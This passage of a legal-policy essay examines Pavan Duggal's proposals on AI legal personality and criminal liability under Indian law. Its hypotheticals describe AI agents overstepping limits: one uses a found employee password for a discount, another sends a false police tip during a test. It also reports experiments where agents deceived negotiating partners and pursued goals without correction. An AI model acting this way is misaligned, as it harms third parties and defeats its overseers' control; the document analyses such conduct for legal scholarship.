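Personality could instead add the AI system to the list of defendants while the lender and developer stayed fully liable. Duggal's other proposals support this reading. He rejects the defence that "the algorithm did it", and a liability shield would let companies use much the same defence. Participants in the online meeting he convened in May 2026 wanted to place liability on those who benefit from and control AI systems, to keep the systems out of what Digital Terminal called "legal weightlessness". The main evidence against this reading, apart from the company comparison,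 is the wording of his attribution principle, which lists the AI system as an alternative to the developer, deployer and operator.

Duggal is therefore better read as treating the AI system as an extra defendant, though this is an inference, because his profile contains no explanation of how the two ideas fit together. On this reading, legal personality would also make little practical difference, because the wholesaler would sue the lender and the developer, who have money, rather than the agent, which has none. A registered AI entity might still be useful as a single name under which to file the logs, the insurance policy and the first claim.

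Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* (2025) discusses a form of limited recognition that leaves ultimate liability with humans. If this is what Duggal wants, a statute would have to say so, for instance by making the deployer guarantee the AI entity's debts. Without such a provision, a court that followed the company comparison would probably start from the rule that the humans behind the entity are not liable for its debts.

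### What Duggal leaves unspecified

Duggal's profile does not explain how an AI entity would get its assets, who would register it, who would represent it in court or how it would end. If the lender could delete the agent when the summons arrived, the wholesaler's claim might disappear with it. When a company winds up, by contrast, its creditors have a claim on the remaining assets ahead of its shareholders.

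It is also unclear what would count as one AI system. The lender may run forty copies of its fraud agent, all built on a model that thousands of other businesses use. The legal person could be the underlying model, the lender's version of it or the single copy that froze the account, and the wholesaler would have a different defendant in each case. If the developer updated the system, someone would have to decide whether the new version owed the old one's debts. Brakel thinks copying makes AI different from everything else the law has given personality, because a company can act only as fast as the humans who direct it.

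Duggal's scale of five autonomy levels might determine which systems qualify, but Digital Terminal's account of the scale does not connect it with personality.

### The wider dispute

Duggal's case for giving AI systems legal personality rests entirely on its usefulness, and almost entirely on having someone to blame when things go wrong. Legal personality could also provide someone to reward when things go right, such as an owner for an AI system's inventions. Other people support it because they think AI systems may come to deserve it.

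The European Parliament considered a similar idea in 2017. Its resolution on robotics asked the European Commission to consider several options, including making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Kurki's chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* quotes this phrase from the committee report that preceded the resolution. The options also included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a registration number for each robot, so the Parliament had at least begun to address the questions that Duggal leaves open. *Beyond Personhood* recounts how the EU later retreated from electronic personality.

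*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo and colleagues and published by Google DeepMind, gives Duggal more support. It treats personality as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate and assign as needed. For example, they could create a "target 'individual' that can be sanctioned" when AI systems make contracts. This gives "limited" a clearer meaning than Duggal's profile does, but the wholesaler would still need the target to have some money.

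The question became openly political in June 2026, when Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that companies with no human behind them could lobby politicians and sue people in court. Brakel sides with Harari and cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters wanted AI always to be treated as a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personality.

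Brakel distinguishes a "thin" personality, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from a "thick" one that adds political rights. Duggal asks for the thin kind, so the worry about liability shields applies to his proposal. Harari's worry does too, unless Duggal would require a human representative. Brakel's worries about mass-produced voters and about AI systems using free-speech rights to flood public debate don't apply, because they concern political rights.

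Limited and full legal personality may be harder to separate in politics than in theory. The newsletter Future of Citizenship agrees that AI is a bad fit for corporate-style personality, because humans run companies, but says the idea has some benefits and deserves proper analysis. It attributes the push for bans to fear that a limited status would lead to a fuller one. Some US states have already moved to prohibit legal personality for AI, and Harari wants a global ban, which would presumably rule out Duggal's limited version too.

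## Who is criminally liable, on Duggal's view, when an autonomous system breaks the law?

Duggal has not given a full answer. He argues that criminal law based on mens rea doesn't work for AI agents, and he wants penalties that deter, but the only new crime he has clearly called for is the use of deepfakes. His rule that accountability grows with autonomy suggests that whoever gave the agent its autonomy would be liable, but it doesn't specify what a prosecutor would have to prove.

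Much depends on how the AI system came to be involved in the crime. The travel agency's booking agent could feature in three quite different cases:

- **AI as a tool:** A thief tells the agent to buy tickets with stolen card numbers.
- **Carelessness:** The agency lets the agent manage ambulance flights without testing it. The agent cancels one by mistake and the patient dies.
- **A crime nobody intended:** A customer asks for the cheapest fare. The agent finds an airline employee's password in an old email and uses it to get the staff discount.

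### AI as a tool

Most of Duggal's remarks on AI and crime concern people like the thief. His *Regulatory & Governance Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* has a slide headed "AI crimes" and another on attribution in AI-powered "cybercrime as a service", where criminals rent their tools to other criminals. Both slides give only a heading. Attribution presumably means working out who was behind an attack, and a new offence would do little to help with that.

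In Outlook India, Duggal complains that courts have to decide how existing criminal provisions apply to "AI-facilitated offences" without clear guidance from statute. He gives no example of a prosecution that failed for this reason. A thief who uses software to steal is an easy case, because he intends the theft and the software doesn't make him less guilty.

In an undated interview with NDTV, Duggal blames "loopholes in the laws" for the spread of deepfakes and calls for a new law to make their use a punishable offence.

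Some deepfakes are already criminal. A 2024 answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, lists Information Technology Act offences that include identity theft, cheating by personation, violation of privacy and publishing obscene material. NDTV's *3 Years Jail, 1 Lakh Fine* reported that after a fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna went viral, the government reminded platforms of the personation offence, which carries up to three years in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees. Automated fraud and AI-enabled cyber-offences may also fall under existing law, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Comparisons* (2026).

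But LiveLaw's *Deepfakes & Deception* partly supports Duggal. These provisions apply to deepfakes only indirectly, and prosecutors often have to force a case into an older category. For example, a realistic video of a politician resigning might deceive millions of people without cheating anyone out of money or showing anything obscene.

Duggal's proposed offence is too broad as worded, because it would cover a film studio that uses a deepfake to make an actor look younger with his consent. The offence needs a mental element, such as intent to deceive, and a maximum sentence, neither of which he proposed in the interview.

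### Carelessness

In his slides, Duggal warns auditors that relying on ChatGPT could expose them to "criminal trials" as well as civil suits, but he doesn't name a crime. Another slide mentions a duty of care for AI developers only as a heading. According to his Udemy profile, his 2026 frameworks propose "deterrence penalties for AI malfeasance", but the profile doesn't specify who would face them, how large they would be, or whether a criminal court or a regulator would impose them.

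Digital Terminal reported that Duggal used his May 2026 keynote to ask industry to adopt a "Reasonable Agentic AI Governance Standard". A court could measure a company's carelessness against such a standard, but the report did not describe its contents.

Indian law already punishes some carelessness. Under section 106 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the Indian Penal Code in July 2024, a rash or negligent act that causes death carries up to five years in prison. Section 125 covers rash or negligent acts that endanger life or personal safety, even if nobody is hurt. A manager who put an untested AI agent in charge of ambulance flights could face charges under either section without proof that she intended anyone to die.

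Indian courts have applied negligence law to complicated industrial failures before. In 2010, a court in Bhopal convicted Union Carbide India and seven of its former executives of causing death by negligence in the 1984 gas disaster. The executives received two-year sentences.

These offences protect life and safety, not money, so the wholesaler whose account the fraud agent froze could not rely on them, however careless the lender had been.

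Prosecutors may also charge the person nearest the machine. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had looked away from the road, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Duggal's autonomy rule would shift attention back to Uber, which had decided how much the car could do by itself.

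### Companies and their officers

Companies can be criminally liable under Indian law. The Sanhita defines "person" to include "any company or association or body of persons", whether or not it is incorporated. A company can't go to prison, but in *Standard Chartered Bank v. Directorate of Enforcement* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this does not protect it from prosecution for an offence that carries a mandatory prison term. The court can impose the fine alone.

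A company also can't escape criminal liability on the ground that it has no mind. In *Iridium India Telecom v. Motorola* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed a cheating complaint against Motorola to proceed, reasoning that the law can attribute the guilty mind of the people who control a company to the company itself.

Under the general criminal law, a director is not guilty just because the company is. The Supreme Court held in *Sunil Bharti Mittal v. Central Bureau of Investigation* (2015) that a director's liability requires evidence of their own active role and criminal intent, unless a statute provides otherwise.

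Under section 85 of the Information Technology Act, when a company breaks the Act, whoever was in charge of its business at the time is also guilty, unless they prove that they didn't know about the breach or that they exercised all due diligence to prevent it. Officers are also guilty if they consented to the breach or if it resulted from their neglect. The Act's criminal provisions therefore already contain a reverse burden of proof, although Duggal calls the Act inadequate for AI.

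On 2 January 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent X a notice about obscene images of women that people had made with its chatbot Grok. LiveLaw (2026) reported that the ministry warned of serious penal consequences for X and its officers. The Tribune quoted the ministry as threatening action under both the Information Technology Act and the Sanhita. Duggal's article in Outlook India appeared the following month, but it does not discuss officers' criminal liability.

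### When nobody intended the crime

Liability for the stolen password is harder to assign, because the Information Technology Act makes it a crime to use another person's password "fraudulently or dishonestly". The agent used the password but isn't a legal person, and the customer only wanted a cheap ticket. If nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing, there is no manager's guilty mind to attribute to the company. Section 85 doesn't help, because it applies only once the company has committed an offence.

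Duggal seems to have had this sort of case in mind in May 2026, when he listed mens rea crimes among the doctrines that fail for AI agents because they presuppose a human actor. An article on Indian law published by Chambers similarly says that an agent's decisions may lack intention and that the causes of the harm may be spread across several companies and components.

Duggal is right that a prosecutor would probably have nobody to convict over the password, but that doesn't mean the law has failed. A courier who unknowingly delivers stolen goods isn't a thief, and most people would not want a law that made him one. The airline can still sue for the lost fare. To show that the criminal law is inadequate, Duggal needs to explain why someone deserves punishment when civil law could compensate the victim. The report of his keynote contains no such argument. In his ANI interview the following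 week, carried by Tribune, he called for an AI accountability authority and remedies for victims but didn't name an offence.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay offer a way to hold someone responsible without claiming that software has a guilty mind. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts have always inferred intent from conduct and have sometimes attributed it to companies. Gervais and Nay would therefore examine the decision to deploy the agent. A company may be reckless if it knows its agent may well break rules to reach its goal and releases it into a risky setting without safeguards, even if nobody foresaw the particular crime.

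In one of Gervais and Nay's experiments, AI agents kept pursuing an objective through a series of failures, changing strategy without human correction. In another, agents negotiating with each other used deceptive tactics that nobody had specified. Gervais and Nay argue that as such evidence accumulates, companies can less plausibly call the resulting harm an accident. A company that deliberately avoids testing its agent could face a charge based on wilful blindness, which treats a decision not to find out as equivalent to knowledge.

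This answers Duggal's diagnosis well, but only for crimes where recklessness is enough for guilt. The password offence requires dishonesty, so the agency might be reckless without committing it. Gervais and Nay themselves call criminal law the "least tractable" area for AI harm and want to keep it as a backstop.

Mukherjee and Chang share more of Duggal's pessimism. They agree that AI autonomy can obscure the human intent on which criminal liability depends, but their remedy is better evidence. They propose that courts examine three observable features of an AI system: how it pursues goals, as a proxy for intent; what it predicts, as a proxy for foresight; and its safety architecture, as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would then use a graph of the links between people, companies and AI systems to help divide the blame.

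The safety evidence seems the most useful in a criminal trial, because people chose the safeguards. The agent's goals are weaker evidence. The booking agent's behaviour might show that it put a low price above everything else, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody at the agency knew or wanted this. The five case studies in *Operational Agency* cover tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, so they don't show whether the method could meet the criminal standard of proof.

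### A false police tip

Suppose an AI company gives one of its own models live internet access for an internal test, and the model sends a false tip about an unsolved murder to an Indian police website. Nobody at the company notices for two months. Duggal does not analyze this case himself, so any account of how his rules would apply to it is a reconstruction.

Section 240 of the Sanhita punishes someone who gives information about an offence that they know or believe to be false. A prosecutor would therefore need to identify a person who knew or believed that the tip was false.

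The model wrote the tip, but the law doesn't treat the model as a person. Nobody at the company knew about the tip when the model sent it, so there is no knowledge to attribute to the company, and probably nobody has committed this crime.

Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the company's liability would depend on what it knew about the risk beforehand. The company may have been careless to give a model live internet access without blocking it from submitting forms, but that doesn't mean it knew the tip was false. Wilful blindness also seems a poor fit, because the model sent the tip during a test, and Gervais and Nay want companies to test their systems. A second false tip would be harder to excuse, since the company would then know that its model might send one.

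Duggal's autonomy rule is unusually easy to apply here, because the company is the developer, deployer and user. It clearly granted the autonomy, so it could not argue that "the algorithm did it". But it wouldn't need that defence, because the prosecutor would fail to prove knowledge. The rule would change the verdict only if it removed the need to prove knowledge, and the company would then be guilty of a lie that no human told.

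His logging duty might make more difference. A complete log could show when staff had a chance to notice the tip, though only if somebody read it. A duty to check the logs and report such incidents within a few days would address the two-month delay more directly. Duggal's May proposals include a Global AI Harms Registry, but Digital Terminal doesn't specify who would have to report to it or how quickly.

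### What a new offence could cover

Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could create endangerment offences for releasing inadequately controlled AI systems into high-risk settings. The prosecutor would have to prove that the company created an unjustifiable risk, not that anyone intended the harm. India's section 125 already works this way for risks to life and safety. Extending this approach to hacking or financial loss would fill much of the gap Duggal describes, but a vague offence could deter companies from releasing useful systems.

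In 2026, several US senators from both parties went further and pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. The senators at least name whom they want to prosecute, but their push covers both misuse and rogue agents, which need different rules. A user who orders an attack has a guilty mind, while a user whose agent launches one unprompted may not.

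### Could a court punish an AI system?

Duggal's idea of limited legal personality for AI would remove one obstacle to prosecuting an AI system. The Sanhita makes "every person" liable to punishment, and its definition of "person" is open-ended, so a statute that made an AI system a legal person might bring it within the criminal law. Duggal doesn't say whether he wants this. His profile connects AI personality with attributing liability but does not mention prosecution.

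Mens rea would remain a problem. A company's guilty mind comes from the people who control it, but if nobody at the travel agency knew about the password, there would be no human knowledge to attribute to an AI entity. Parliament would have to decide what in the software counted as dishonesty, and the comparison with companies doesn't help with that.

Punishing an AI entity is even harder. The Sanhita's punishments are death, life imprisonment, other imprisonment, forfeiture of property, fines and community service. Imprisonment would not punish software, community service would differ little from its ordinary work, and a fine or forfeiture requires assets that the AI entity may not have.

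Deleting the software is the closest equivalent to a death sentence, but the developer could run another copy the same day. Gervais and Nay make a similar point about agents that can reappear in new forms. If the court ordered the developer to delete every copy, the loss would fall mainly on the developer and its customers. Deleting every copy might be a sensible safety measure, but a regulator could order it without prosecuting the software. IMDA's working group in Singapore started from the position that AI agents "cannot be meaningfully held accountable for harm".
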